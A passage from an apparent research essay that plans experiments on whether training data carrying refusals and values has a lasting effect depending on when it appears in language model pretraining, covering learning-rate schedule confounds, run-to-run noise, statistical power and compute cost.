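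The learning rate for the opposing examples has to be high enough to weaken refusals but low enough for differences between the copies to show. The same rate can also affect a longer-pretrained model more strongly, as Springer and colleagues found. It is safest to repeat the test at three or four rates and trust a ranking only if it holds at all of them. Each copy also needs several runs, each with the examples in a different order, and every checkpoint should use the same set of orders.

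Even with these controls, a model that learns to refuse later in pretraining has also had more pretraining when the opposing training begins. To separate the two, the experimenter can train one copy to refuse at 50 billion tokens, continue its ordinary pretraining to 500 billion, and then train it on just enough refusals to bring its refusal rate back to 80%. The experimenter trains a second copy to refuse only once it reaches 500 billion tokens. Both copies then have the same amount of pretraining and refuse equally often, but only the first was trained to refuse early.

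Suppose the first copy has a half-life of 450 examples and the second 300. The early lessons have left a lasting effect, but the first copy may also have trained on more refusals in total. A third copy could get the same number of first lessons at 300 billion tokens as the first copy got at 50 billion, then the same top-up to 80% at 500 billion. If its half-life is also about 450, an earlier lesson helps, but nothing is special about the first 50 billion tokens. If its half-life is closer to 300, even though it had 250 billion fewer tokens in which to forget, the early lessons had an effect that the same number of later ones did not. That would be good evidence for at least a sensitive period.

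## Separating timing from learning-rate decay

The half-life test takes its checkpoints from a stretch of training with a constant learning rate. In many of the timing comparisons so far, the learning rate fell between the earlier and later onsets, so the model received updates of different sizes from early and late data. Unlike forgetting, a falling learning rate can give early data an advantage even if the model is equally able to learn throughout training.

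### Larger updates, more overwriting

If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, it averages 85% of the peak for value-laden data placed between 10% and 20% of the way through the run, and 15% for the same data placed between 80% and 90%. Each late document therefore moves the weights less than a fifth as far.

Later training also overwrites the effects of the early data much more than those of the late data. If we add up the learning rates of all the steps in the run, 64% of the total comes after the early window and only 1% after the late one. Testing each model after an equal number of further tokens wouldn't solve this, because the tenth of the run after the early window has 15 times the summed learning rate of the tenth after the late one.

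Whether larger updates or later overwriting matters more depends on the optimiser. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* works this out for AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW's weight decay gradually dilutes earlier updates. The update at step *i* contributes to the final weights in proportion to

*c*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ*λ* · (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₁*λ*) · (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₂*λ*) · … · (1 − *η*_T*λ*)

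where *η*ᵢ is the learning rate at step *i*, *λ* is the strength of the weight decay and *T* is the last step. The first factor is the size of the update, and the others are the dilution by later steps. The ratio *τ* = 1/(*ηλT*), with *η* at its peak, gives the share of the run over which AdamW roughly averages its updates. A weight decay of 0.1 gave a *τ* of about 0.1 in the paper's models with 610 million weights.

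The next table gives the formula's values for the middle of three windows, ignoring warmup. A value of 1 is the contribution of an update made at the peak learning rate on the last step.

| Window | Linear decay, *τ* = 0.1 | Linear decay, *τ* = 1 | Constant rate, *τ* = 0.1 | Constant rate, *τ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.0002 | 0.43 |
| 50–60% | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
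| 80–90% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

In the first column, data from the middle of the run counts most, which an experimenter could mistake for a sensitive period. The second column differs only in that weight decay is ten times lower, and there the earliest data counts four times as much as the latest. At a constant learning rate, the latest data always counts most. All of these patterns can arise without any change in how readily the model learns.

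Memorisation experiments show a similar dependence on the schedule. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted strings in fine-tuning data and scored how strongly the model had memorised them. At a constant learning rate, the median score was 3.68 for strings planted early, 8.74 for those planted in the middle and 13.29 for those planted late. With cosine decay, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve, early strings scored 8.76 and middle ones 8.16.

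### Re-evaluating old batches

The formula only approximates what a model retains, because an early update can also lose its effect as the rest of the network changes. The re-evaluation curves of Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measure retention directly:

*L*_re(*t*) = error of the final model on the batch from step *t*

This curve would be flat if the model retained all batches equally well, since every batch is a random sample of the same mixture. A dip shows that the final model fits text from that part of training unusually well. The measurement needs only one training run and no further weight updates.

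To test whether the re-evaluation curve predicts the best place for special data, they trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each. Five billion of those tokens came from a mixture rich in code, which they inserted into a different tenth of training in each of ten runs. They repeated this sweep under three learning-rate schedules. Under all three, the model predicted code best when the mixture was inserted where the curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The error on new text fell quickly after the drop, but the best place for the code was before the drop.

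These ten-position sweeps used a fixed dose and produced clear timing effects, as predicted from a curve for ordinary text. That curve can therefore serve as a baseline in a study of dispositions.

Models that receive moral reflections throughout pretraining, as in the study by Minder and colleagues, would suit this comparison. If the order of the batches is known, an experimenter can measure the final model's error on the reflections from each tenth of training and on the ordinary text from the same batches. The benefit of having trained on a text is how much lower the error is on that text than on new text of the same kind. Suppose this benefit rises from 0.00 in the first tenth to 0.04 in the last for ordinary text, but is 0.04 in both for reflections. Both kinds of text had the same learning rates and the same later overwriting, so something about the reflections must have made the benefit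 of the early ones persist.

However, this would only show that the model remembers the wording of its early reflections. It can keep the disposition after forgetting the wording, or act against the reflections while still remembering them. The curves are also hard to compare between runs, because the paper found that their absolute values only weakly predicted the best placement when optimiser settings differed. Re-evaluation is most useful for choosing which onsets to include in a sweep and estimating how much they would differ because of the optimiser alone.

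### A ranking that reverses with the schedule

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) is the clearest test of the learning-rate schedule's influence, with over 250 training runs. Most of its specialised data was mathematical text. One of its two models had 630 million weights and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate after warmup. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It had 3 billion weights in total and had already trained on 40 billion tokens.

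The researchers continued training the first model for another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics. For each percentage, they varied when the mathematics appeared and how the learning rate changed, then measured the final prediction error on new mathematical text. The table shows two arrangements with 10% mathematics.

| Arrangement of the mathematics | Constant rate | Rate falls throughout | Rate falls in the last 4% |
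|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else in the last tenth | 1.542 | 1.679 | 1.516 |
| Share rises from 0 to 100% over the last fifth | 1.549 | 1.661 | 1.520 |

The later, more concentrated arrangement gives the lower error when the learning rate is constant, but the earlier one does when the rate falls throughout. The two models in each column had the same starting weights, learning-rate schedule and amount of mathematics, so the change in schedule alone reversed the ranking.

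Mixing the mathematics with web text over a longer period had a larger effect. When the learning rate fell throughout, making mathematics 20% of the text over the last half of the stage reduced the error to 1.611, compared with 1.679 for pure mathematics at the end. The model saw the mixed-in mathematics at an average of just over a quarter of the peak learning rate, compared with 7% for the pure mathematics. When the learning rate was constant, the pure final stage worked best. The mixture-of-experts model showed the same reversal.

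Even with a falling learning rate, a 10% share from the beginning of the stage gave an error of 1.620, slightly worse than starting halfway. The benefit of mixing also shrank as the budget grew. Under a falling rate, the gap between the best and worst mixtures tested was 0.068 at the smallest budget and 0.007 at the largest.

This study can't locate a critical period, because all its variation falls within roughly the last tenth of the first model's total training. Mathematics placed earlier in training was also more diluted, so the comparison changes timing and concentration together. The study also measures prediction error on mathematics, which is not a disposition. But it shows that a timing effect can change direction when only the learning-rate schedule changes, which undermines any timing claim based on a single schedule with a falling learning rate.

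The paper also cites *How learning rate decay wastes your best data in curriculum-based LLM pretraining* (2026), in which Luo and colleagues ordered training text by quality, with the best text last, and found that strong decay reduced the benefit of this order. They recovered some of the benefit with a gentler final decay or by averaging models. A sweep under strong decay could therefore miss an advantage of late data. The end-only arm of the reflections study has the same problem because all its reflections came while the learning rate fell to zero.

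### The reversal in a model with no critical period

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* explains the reversal with a simple model in which the loss is a quadratic function, shaped like a bowl. Some features matter only for the specialised data. Let *γ*(*t*) be the specialised share of each batch at time *t*, and define

*R*(*s*) = ∫ₛᵀ *η*(*t*) *γ*(*t*) d*t*

This is the summed learning rate of all the specialised training that comes after time *s*. For a feature with curvature *c*, the expected final error is then proportional to

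*A* · e^(−2*cR*(0)) + *N* · ∫₀ᵀ *η*(*s*)² e^(−2*cR*(*s*)) d*s*

The first term is the error left because the model has not finished learning the feature. *A* depends on how far the model started from the right answer. The second term comes from noise. Each update uses a small sample of text, so it moves the weights slightly off course, by an amount that depends on *N*. Only later specialised training can correct this.

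At a constant rate, *R*(0) is the same for every arrangement of a given budget, so the first term doesn't depend on timing. Putting all the specialised data at the end minimises the second term, because the most correction then comes after any earlier noise.

When the learning rate falls, timing also changes the first term. Suppose specialised data makes up a tenth of a run of length 1, and the rate falls linearly from 1 to 0. If all the specialised data comes in the last tenth of the run, *R*(0) is 0.005. If it is spread over the last half, as 20% of the data there, *R*(0) is 0.025, which is five times as much learning from the same number of tokens. When the decay is strong enough, this gain outweighs the disadvantage of correcting less of the later noise.

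The curvature *c* never changes, so the model responds to a given update in the same way throughout training. It has no critical period, yet the best time for the specialised data still depends on the schedule. The model isn't meant to capture everything about a language model, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a lasting advantage for earlier data implies a loss of plasticity.

### The "plasticity window" for code

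Training on 80% code gave poor results when it began after 105 of 128 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a plasticity window, after which a larger share of code can't make up for a late start. They keep this claim in the abstract of their conference paper.

The learning rate followed a cosine schedule from a peak of 0.0003 down to 0.000001. By 105 billion tokens, it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, and it averaged about 3% of the peak over the rest of the run. Models that started training on code after 12 billion tokens did so when the learning rate was near its peak.

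Liu and colleagues tested whether a larger share of code can compensate for a later start. They compared three start times, with a larger share for each later start, and performance worsened as the start got later. The last column below weights each code token by the learning rate when the model trained on it, as a fraction of the peak rate.

| Start of code | Share of code | Code tokens | Tokens weighted by learning rate |
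|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 10% | 8.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 63 billion | 20% | 13.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 84 billion | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

Raising the share increased the number of code tokens, but the weighted dose fell by half from the first start to the last. The schedule could explain much of that decline without any loss of plasticity. It explains less of the change between the first two starts, because the weighted dose was almost the same for both.

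A low learning rate also doesn't directly explain why an 80% share of code was worse than a 10% share at the latest start. The learning rates were the same for both shares, and the larger share contained eight times as much code. An abrupt change in the text may disrupt the model, which would then need large updates to adapt. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives some support for this. The developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, this gave the best benchmark score of four configurations, but under a cosine schedule the score was slightly lower than without the change. The developers suggest that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule was too low for the model to adapt, but they haven't tested this yet.

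Liu and colleagues' theoretical analysis can't distinguish the two explanations either. It represents lost plasticity as a factor *s*, between 0 and 1, that multiplies each update and never rises during training:

new weights = old weights − *α* · *s* · gradient

A falling learning rate would enter the equation in the same place as an effect of timing. To separate the two, one could repeat the late start from a model trained at a constant learning rate. If training on 80% code then worked well, the window would be an effect of the learning-rate schedule.

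Other researchers already consider an early window likely. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* aims to influence learning during an "early critical learning period" by occasionally replacing a batch with data the model would otherwise see later. The method continues these replacements throughout training because nobody knows how long the period lasts. This does not establish whether the period exists under a constant learning rate.

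### A constant rate with a cooldown for each branch

The most direct control is to keep the learning rate constant during every exposure and the ordinary training that follows it. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) did this to compare checkpoints within a single run. Under a decaying schedule, each checkpoint would have had a different learning rate, so a fair comparison would have needed a separate run for each one.

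Models trained only at a constant learning rate end with a higher prediction error. But *Mix, Don't Tune* cites Hägele and colleagues' finding that adding a short cooldown matches a cosine schedule with the same amount of computation. An experimenter who branches from one long constant-rate run, as in the designs for misaligned documents and refusals, can therefore end every branch with an identical cooldown on ordinary text.

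A constant learning rate works as a control only if the horizon is fixed, meaning that every branch trains for the same amount after its exposure. *Straight to Zero* (2025) evaluated finished models on their own training batches and found that those trained at a constant rate strongly overfitted the end of the training data, while those whose rate fell linearly to zero did not. If all branches ended at the same total amount of training, the latest exposure would benefit from this overfitting. With a constant rate and a fixed horizon, every exposure gets nominal updates of the same size and is followed by the same amount of overwriting.

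The length of the cooldown is a compromise between keeping the branches' horizons equal and using the recommended proportion of training. *Straight to Zero* used the last 22.5% of steps, which is close to that proportion. This would be 22.5 billion tokens for a branch that ends at 100 billion and 90 billion for one that ends at 400 billion, so the later branch would have a much longer horizon. A cooldown of 20 billion tokens for both keeps the horizons equal, but it is a smaller proportion of the later branch's training. Testing each model before and after the cooldown would show whether this difference affects the results. If the ranking of the models changes during the cooldown, an experimenter can try a second length.

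Exposures at the same learning rate can also change the weights by different proportions. If the weights have doubled in size since the first exposure, an update of the same size produces half the relative change. Experimenters can detect this with little extra work by recording the ratio of update size to weight size during each exposure.

The value-laden documents should not repeat within a window. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models tolerated the most repetition at a constant learning rate, and tolerated less the earlier the decay began. It attributes this to models memorising repeated documents more closely when the learning rate is low. In a sweep that repeats a small set of documents as the learning rate falls, memorisation could therefore look like an effect of age.

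### Resetting the rate at each exposure

If the only available model has a decaying learning rate, an experimenter can raise the rate to the same value at the start of each exposure. This gives early and late data equal updates, and it resembles how developers raise the rate again for midtraining. The control needs the same reset with neutral text, because the reset itself changes the model.

However, resetting the learning rate may remove the effect under study. A reset removed most of the damage from blurred images, and it could likewise restore a language model's ability to learn a disposition. If early and late data gave equal results after a reset, that would show that a developer can introduce the disposition late by raising the rate, but late data might still work less well in a pipeline that never raises it.

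A reset also raises the learning rate more for a late model. Returning to the peak raises the rate by about a ninth at 10% of the way through a linear decay schedule, but tenfold at 90%. The larger jump may erase some of what the model learned at lower rates, so if late exposure had a weaker effect, general damage could be the cause. Measuring ordinary prediction error and the disposition in the control trained on neutral text would help identify it.

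### Pausing the main schedule

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used a separate optimiser for the exposure. They paused the main training and its learning-rate schedule, trained the model on the special data with a separate schedule, and then resumed the main training where it had stopped. The exposure could therefore have the same learning rates at any point in the run.

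Their special data consisted of instructions to add symbols to a pile or remove the top one, followed by a list of the symbols left. A model can predict the list only if it keeps track of the pile. The data had nothing to do with values. The researchers inserted this task before language pretraining, after 25%, 50% or 75% of it, or at the end. The model had 135 million weights and trained on 2.7 billion tokens of language. They then fine-tuned it on questions that require linking several facts, such as where a film's director was born.

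Training on the task helped most at the start, helped less in the middle, and gave no benefit on average at the end. The scores below measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the three sets of questions named in the heading.

| Abstract task | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
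| After language, original rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After language, about a third of that rate | 36.0 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| After language, a tenth of that rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

This result comes closer to showing a critical period than those of most language-model experiments. Neither recency nor larger updates during the exposure can explain the early advantage. The researchers also found the advantage at every checkpoint they tested during language pretraining. They pretrained three models for each condition and fine-tuned each model three times, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

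But the late exposure also damaged existing language skills, which the early exposure could not have done. At the original learning rate, it lowered the MuSiQue score by more than 14 points. Lower rates avoided most of the damage but presumably also taught the model less about the task. The result may therefore mean that the model was too far into training to benefit, or that it did benefit and the damage cancelled the gain.

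Each insertion in the middle was followed by some language training that could repair such damage, but the amount varied. Shinnick and colleagues paused the main learning-rate schedule for the insertions, but it still decayed over the rest of training. Language training resumed at about 91% of its peak learning rate after the insertion at 25% of training, at 59% after the one at 50%, and at 25% after the last. Later insertions therefore left fewer tokens for repair and smaller updates.

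A neutral exposure would help separate damage from lost plasticity. The researchers tested a variant in which the model removes the oldest symbol instead of the newest, and it gave no benefit on the question sets even when it came first. An experimenter could insert this variant at all five points to estimate how much damage a similar task does at each age. If the original task beat the variant by the same margin at every point, the model would have learned equally well early and late. A margin that shrank with age would be better evidence of a critical period. For dispositions, the equivalent would be neutral dialogues in the same format as the refusals, trained with the same separate optimiser.

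A second experiment suggests that later exposure doesn't always damage a model. Some models that had started with the task received it again at 25%, 50% and 75% of language pretraining. They did better on two of the question sets than models that had the task only at the start, but worse on MuSiQue. Perhaps later exposure is less disruptive if the model has already learned the task. Value-laden text should be even less disruptive because it is ordinary language, but the experiment still needs a test of general ability before and after the exposure.

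Another flaw of pausing the schedule is that the main optimiser resumes with running averages of gradients from before the exposure. The controls should therefore also pause, train on neutral text with a new optimiser, and then resume with the main one.

### Crossing timing with the schedule

An experimenter needs more than one learning-rate schedule to measure how much a timing effect depends on the schedule, and can run the same onsets under both a constant rate and a falling one. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, did this for the order of fine-tuning data, using a model with 7 billion weights. The data contained problems written under two correct but incompatible conventions. Chen arranged these problems in ten orders, from mixing the conventions in every batch to finishing one before starting the other.

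Training order had a larger effect on which convention the model used than on how many problems it could solve. Across eight of the arrangements, the share of one convention varied by about 4 percentage points under a cosine schedule and by 22 points at a constant learning rate. Training on one convention and then the other led to a strong preference under both schedules.

This preference is somewhat like a disposition, because the model can solve the problem either way and uses one. The result suggests that a null finding under a falling learning rate doesn't rule out an order effect, since the decay may have averaged it away. A constant rate can also preserve an order effect that a normal cooldown would remove. However, Chen studied fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the comparison of orders did not meet its registered criterion on a second model.

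In a crossed experiment on refusals, an early advantage that appeared only under a decaying learning rate would most likely come from larger early updates. At a constant rate, recency would be the natural explanation for a late advantage that appeared only when all runs ended after the same total amount of training. If late data still did better when each run was tested a fixed amount of training after exposure, that would suggest the early model was too weak to learn the disposition.

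An early advantage at a constant learning rate, with equal doses and horizons, could support a critical period if it persists after an identical cooldown. It should also be larger than the early advantage for a neutral habit taught in the same windows. If the advantage disappeared under the falling schedule, the claim would hold only for constant-rate training, and a developer using a falling schedule would have no reason to move the data.

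The experimenter also has to vary the learning rate of the late exposure, because the late model might simply need larger updates. Suppose an exposure at 10% of training lowers the attack success rate by 15 points after the horizon and cooldown, and an equal exposure at 70% lowers it by 8. The experimenter then repeats the late exposure at half, twice and four times its original learning rate, with matching controls. If doubling the learning rate lowers the attack success rate by 15 points too, a developer can make up for the late start by changing the schedule, so the window is at most a sensitive period. If no learning rate lowers it by more than 9 points without harming the model's general abilities, and a larger dose doesn't help either, learning-rate decay can't explain the difference.

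## A combined design, its confounds and its cost

A timing experiment has to hold the learning rate and other conditions fixed, and no language model experiment has yet held them all fixed at once. The table covers the experiments that come closest. A horizon of zero means that the exposure ran to the end of pretraining.

| Experiment | Same dose | Same horizon | Same total training | Same learning rate | Pretraining runs per arm | Early-only arm |
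|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, swapped pronouns | No | Yes, zero | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| Tice and colleagues, documents about AI | No | Yes, zero | Nearly | No | 1 | No |
| Sam and colleagues, safety package | No | Yes, zero | Yes | Until the last 10% | 1 | No |
| Minder and colleagues, reflections | Yes | Yes, zero | Same training tokens | No | 1 | No |
| Feng and colleagues, music split between stages | Yes | Yes, the third stage | Yes | No | 1 | No |
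| Lu and colleagues, order of safety and web text | Yes | No | Yes | Same procedure for both texts | 1 | Yes |
| Shinnick and colleagues, abstract task | Yes | No | Yes | During the exposure | 3 | Yes |

Shinnick and colleagues use the most controls, but their abstract task has nothing to do with dispositions. Lu and colleagues measure refusals in their order test. They trained two copies of one model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Identical preference training then lowered refusal, averaged over three tests, by 21 points in the copy trained on safety text last and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first. The two positions were only 500 million tokens apart, so this is evidence about recency and only weak evidence about a window earlier in pretraining.

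### Thirty-six training runs

A design that adds the missing controls could use models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the smaller of the two sizes that Minder and colleagues used. It would have six arms. Five would each train on 500 million tokens of value-laden text, making up 5% of the text in a 10-billion-token window. The window would start at a different point in each arm, after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 billion tokens. The sixth arm, a control, would never train on value-laden text.

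The value-laden text is half refusals and half stories in which an AI resolves a dilemma, because refusals and value choices responded differently to timing in Minder and colleagues' experiments. The control trains on neutral documents of the same length and format in all five windows. Each exposed arm replaces these documents with value-laden text in only one window.

Every arm runs under two learning-rate schedules. One stays constant after the warmup and ends with a cooldown over the last 10 billion tokens, and the other falls steadily from its peak to zero. Each combination of arm and schedule runs with three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the text, for a total of 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 runs.

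All the runs train on the same total number of tokens, so their horizons range from 90 billion tokens down to 10 billion. To compare equal horizons as well, the experimenter ends copies of the constant-rate runs early. When each of the four earlier windows closes, a copy of the model goes straight into the 10-billion-token cooldown. The run with the latest window already ends this way, so exactly 10 billion tokens of ordinary training follow every exposure. Copies of the control branch off at the same four points, so each exposed model has a control of equal length. These shortened runs add 24 models, for a total of 60.

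All 60 models then go through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the experimenter tests them before, between and after these stages. The persistence test comes last and measures half-lives, as in the test for checkpoints.

The persistence test needs several fine-tuning runs per model, each with its own seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the seed. A difference of that size between two arms would look like a substantial effect of timing.

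### What each explanation predicts

Every exposed arm receives the same dose, so a larger dose can't explain a difference between them. The other rival explanations predict different patterns across the three comparisons. Each row of the table assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Constant rate, equal horizon | Constant rate, equal total | Falling rate, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|
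| Recency | No difference | Latest window strongest | Latest window strongest |
| Larger updates early on | No difference | No difference | Earliest window strongest |
| A model too weak early on | Earliest window weakest | Earliest window weakest | Earliest window weakest |
| Early sensitive or critical period | Early windows strongest | Early windows strongest | Early windows strongest |

Several explanations may be true at once. For example, forgetting could cancel an early advantage in the comparison at equal totals, but the comparison at equal horizons would still show it. A model that is too weak at first and then goes through a sensitive period would respond most to the windows at 20 or 40 billion tokens, so the design needs more than two onsets.

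To tell a sensitive period from a critical one, the experimenter still has to repeat the latest exposure with larger doses and higher learning rates. Each repeat can start from the control run's checkpoint at 80 billion tokens, so it takes only a fifth of the compute of a full run.

The size of the follow-up dose matters, because a fixed number of tokens is a smaller share of a model's training so far the later it comes. In what was in effect a timing sweep with a fixed dose, Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens of safety text to checkpoints that had trained on 49 billion, 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Compared with web text, the safety text prevented the loss of 9.1 points of refusal during later preference training at the earliest checkpoint, 3.0 points at the middle one and 0.5 points at the last.

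Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking relative dose, although the decline itself is uncertain because the middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. When they kept the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the exposure, they found a clear effect with 50 million tokens but almost none with 5 million. If they are right, a model needs proportionally more value-laden text the longer it has trained. That would be a sensitive period with no definite end, because the required dose would rise steadily throughout training. To test this in the combined design, an experimenter could give the window at 80 billion tokens four times the dose of the one at 20 billion, although this would also raise the concentration from 5% to 20%.

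### How large a gap three seeds can detect

Let *σ* be the standard deviation between models that differ only in their random seed, and *n* the number of seeds per arm. The smallest gap between two arms that an experiment will usually detect is roughly

gap = (1.96 + 0.84) · *σ* · √(2/*n*)

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three seeds, that gap is 2.8 × 2 × 0.816, or about 4.6 points.

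The figure of 2 points comes from ability tests. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes with three seeds each. At the largest size, 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points of accuracy for some collections on most tasks.

Refusals vary more. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took the 75 largest DataDecide models and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's average compliance typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for models trained on the same collection of text. Ranking two collections by testing one model from each gave the opposite order from the full set of models in 23.4% of comparisons.

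The next table applies the formula to the comparisons in the combined design, with both estimates of the noise.

| Comparison | *σ* = 2 points | *σ* = 3.44 points |
|---|---|---|
| One window against another, equal totals, one schedule | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| One window against another, equal horizons, each minus its own control | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Windows at 20 and 40 billion against 60 and 80 billion, both schedules together | 2.3 | 3.9 |
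| Whether this early–late gap differs between the schedules | 4.6 | 7.9 |

The comparison at equal horizons is the fairest but the noisiest, because it involves four averages, while the comparison at equal totals involves two. Pooling windows and schedules gives the most sensitive test, but it makes sense only if timing has a similar effect under both schedules.

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats *σ* as known. If the experimenter estimates *σ* from only the six runs being compared, the gap of 4.6 points rises to about 6.1. Estimating it from all 36 runs gives about 4.8, if the noise is similar in every arm.

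A gap of 19 points, like the one between Minder and colleagues' larger models on the dilemmas, would be easy to detect. The 4-point gap between their smaller models would probably go undetected. With the noise that Chang and colleagues measured for jailbreaks, detecting a gap of 4.6 points would take nine seeds per arm.

Post-training each model more than once reduces the noise a little and takes almost no extra compute. Within one collection of text, Chang and colleagues traced about 63% of the variation in compliance to the pretraining run and 37% to the post-training seed. Post-training every model twice and averaging the results would therefore reduce the noise from 3.44 to about 3.1 points. More post-training runs can't remove the noise that comes from pretraining.

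Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers whose training error had spiked. At that rate, one or two of this design's 36 runs would be outliers, and one bad run can shift the average of a three-run arm by several points. The experimenter should decide beforehand which spikes in ordinary training error disqualify a run, so that nobody drops a run because its refusals look odd.

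### Weak early models and saturated tests

Early in the first window, the model can hardly learn a disposition. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is a fifth of the way through the window. They also cite studies in which several basic circuits emerged in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens. If the first window has a weak effect, the experimenter should check how well the model predicted new value-laden text at the end of that window. A model that predicted it no better than the control had learned little that it could later forget.

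An early-finished model might also have learned the disposition but be unable to show it, because after 20 billion tokens it can't follow the test questions. A positive control, an extra model that trains on value-laden text from the start until it is tested, would reveal this. If even this model scores the same as the unexposed control after 20 billion tokens, the test doesn't work that early in training, and a null result there is not evidence about timing.

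Tests can also be too easy. When Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, the attack success rate fell sharply with the first few examples but little further beyond 5%. The experimenter could therefore post-train a second copy of each model without safety examples, which leaves more room for differences from pretraining to show. Recording the probability that a model assigns to a refusal also helps. Magnusson and colleagues found a similar benefit for programming tasks that were too hard for their small models. The number of correct answers hardly predicted which text would be best for a larger model, but the probability assigned to the right answer predicted it in 80% of comparisons.

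The automatic judge that labels answers as refusals adds another source of error. In the jailbreak study, the judge missed many refusals and put average compliance at 52.8%. Checking its labels by hand lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Such errors do limited harm if they affect every arm equally, but a model trained on thoughtful refusals may word its own refusals unusually, and the judge may miss more of them. The experimenter should hand-label a sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from.

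### Synthetic text and hidden differences

A language model has to write most of the value-laden text. Apart from its values, this text is usually cleaner, more uniform and closer in style to an assistant's answers than web pages are. Lu and colleagues found that synthetic educational text unrelated to safety also protected refusals on one of their three tests and partly on another. When Minder and colleagues replaced their moral reflections with plain summaries, resistance to jailbreaks still improved slightly. The model that writes the value-laden documents should therefore also write the neutral ones, with the same instructions about length, format and tone.

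Moving documents can also change what surrounds them. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted a fixed set of text samples by linguistic measures such as word frequency. Sorting by frequency put more code and programming questions early in training and more general web text late, so they can't attribute the results to word frequency alone. The combined design instead replaces a neutral document with a value-laden one and leaves everything else where it was.

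Post-training can hide a difference that later training reveals. Lu and colleagues' copy with safety text and their copy with web text hardly differed after supervised fine-tuning, but refusals then fell by 24.0 points in the first and 32.2 in the second during preference training. The gap was similar when the researchers instead rewarded the copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusals fell by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text and 16.9 in the other.

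The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on ability tests. Each arm of the combined design therefore needs tests of excessive refusal and general ability. Otherwise, a longer-lasting habit of refusing everything could be mistaken for a longer-lasting disposition to refuse harmful requests.

The data for the persistence test must not contain safety examples. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, and compliance with one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought every model back to about 2%, which erased any difference between the arms. On the dilemmas and the constitution questions, the models with early reflections kept their lead after the chemistry training.

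### Too many comparisons

Five windows form ten pairs, so with two schedules, two dispositions and three stages of testing, the experimenter could make 120 comparisons. If timing had no effect, about six would appear significant by chance. Correcting for the ten pairs alone raises the smallest detectable gap from 4.6 to 6.0 points.

It is better to name one main comparison for each disposition in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. The pooled comparison of the windows at 20 and 40 billion tokens with those at 60 and 80 billion is a good choice because it leaves out the window in which the model may be too weak, and because recency works against an early advantage. If the result is null, the comparison at equal horizons can show whether forgetting was responsible, but only for fairly large effects.

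Results for individual attacks deserve particular caution because they can vary between pretraining runs on the same text. When one jailbreak template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one of Chang and colleagues' models, the order was reversed in a quarter of cases on a model from another such run. The most effective template was the same in only 27% of these pairs of models. If one arm is vulnerable to role-play and another to persuasion, the cause may therefore be the particular run rather than timing.

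### The cost in processor-hours

Training a model takes roughly

*C* = 6 · *N* · *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, *C* is 1.0 × 10²¹. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. One run then takes about 700 H100-hours.

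The table also gives figures for a larger version of the design, with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, in which every window and horizon is five times as long.

| | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per run | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 9.0 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours per run | 710 | 6,250 |
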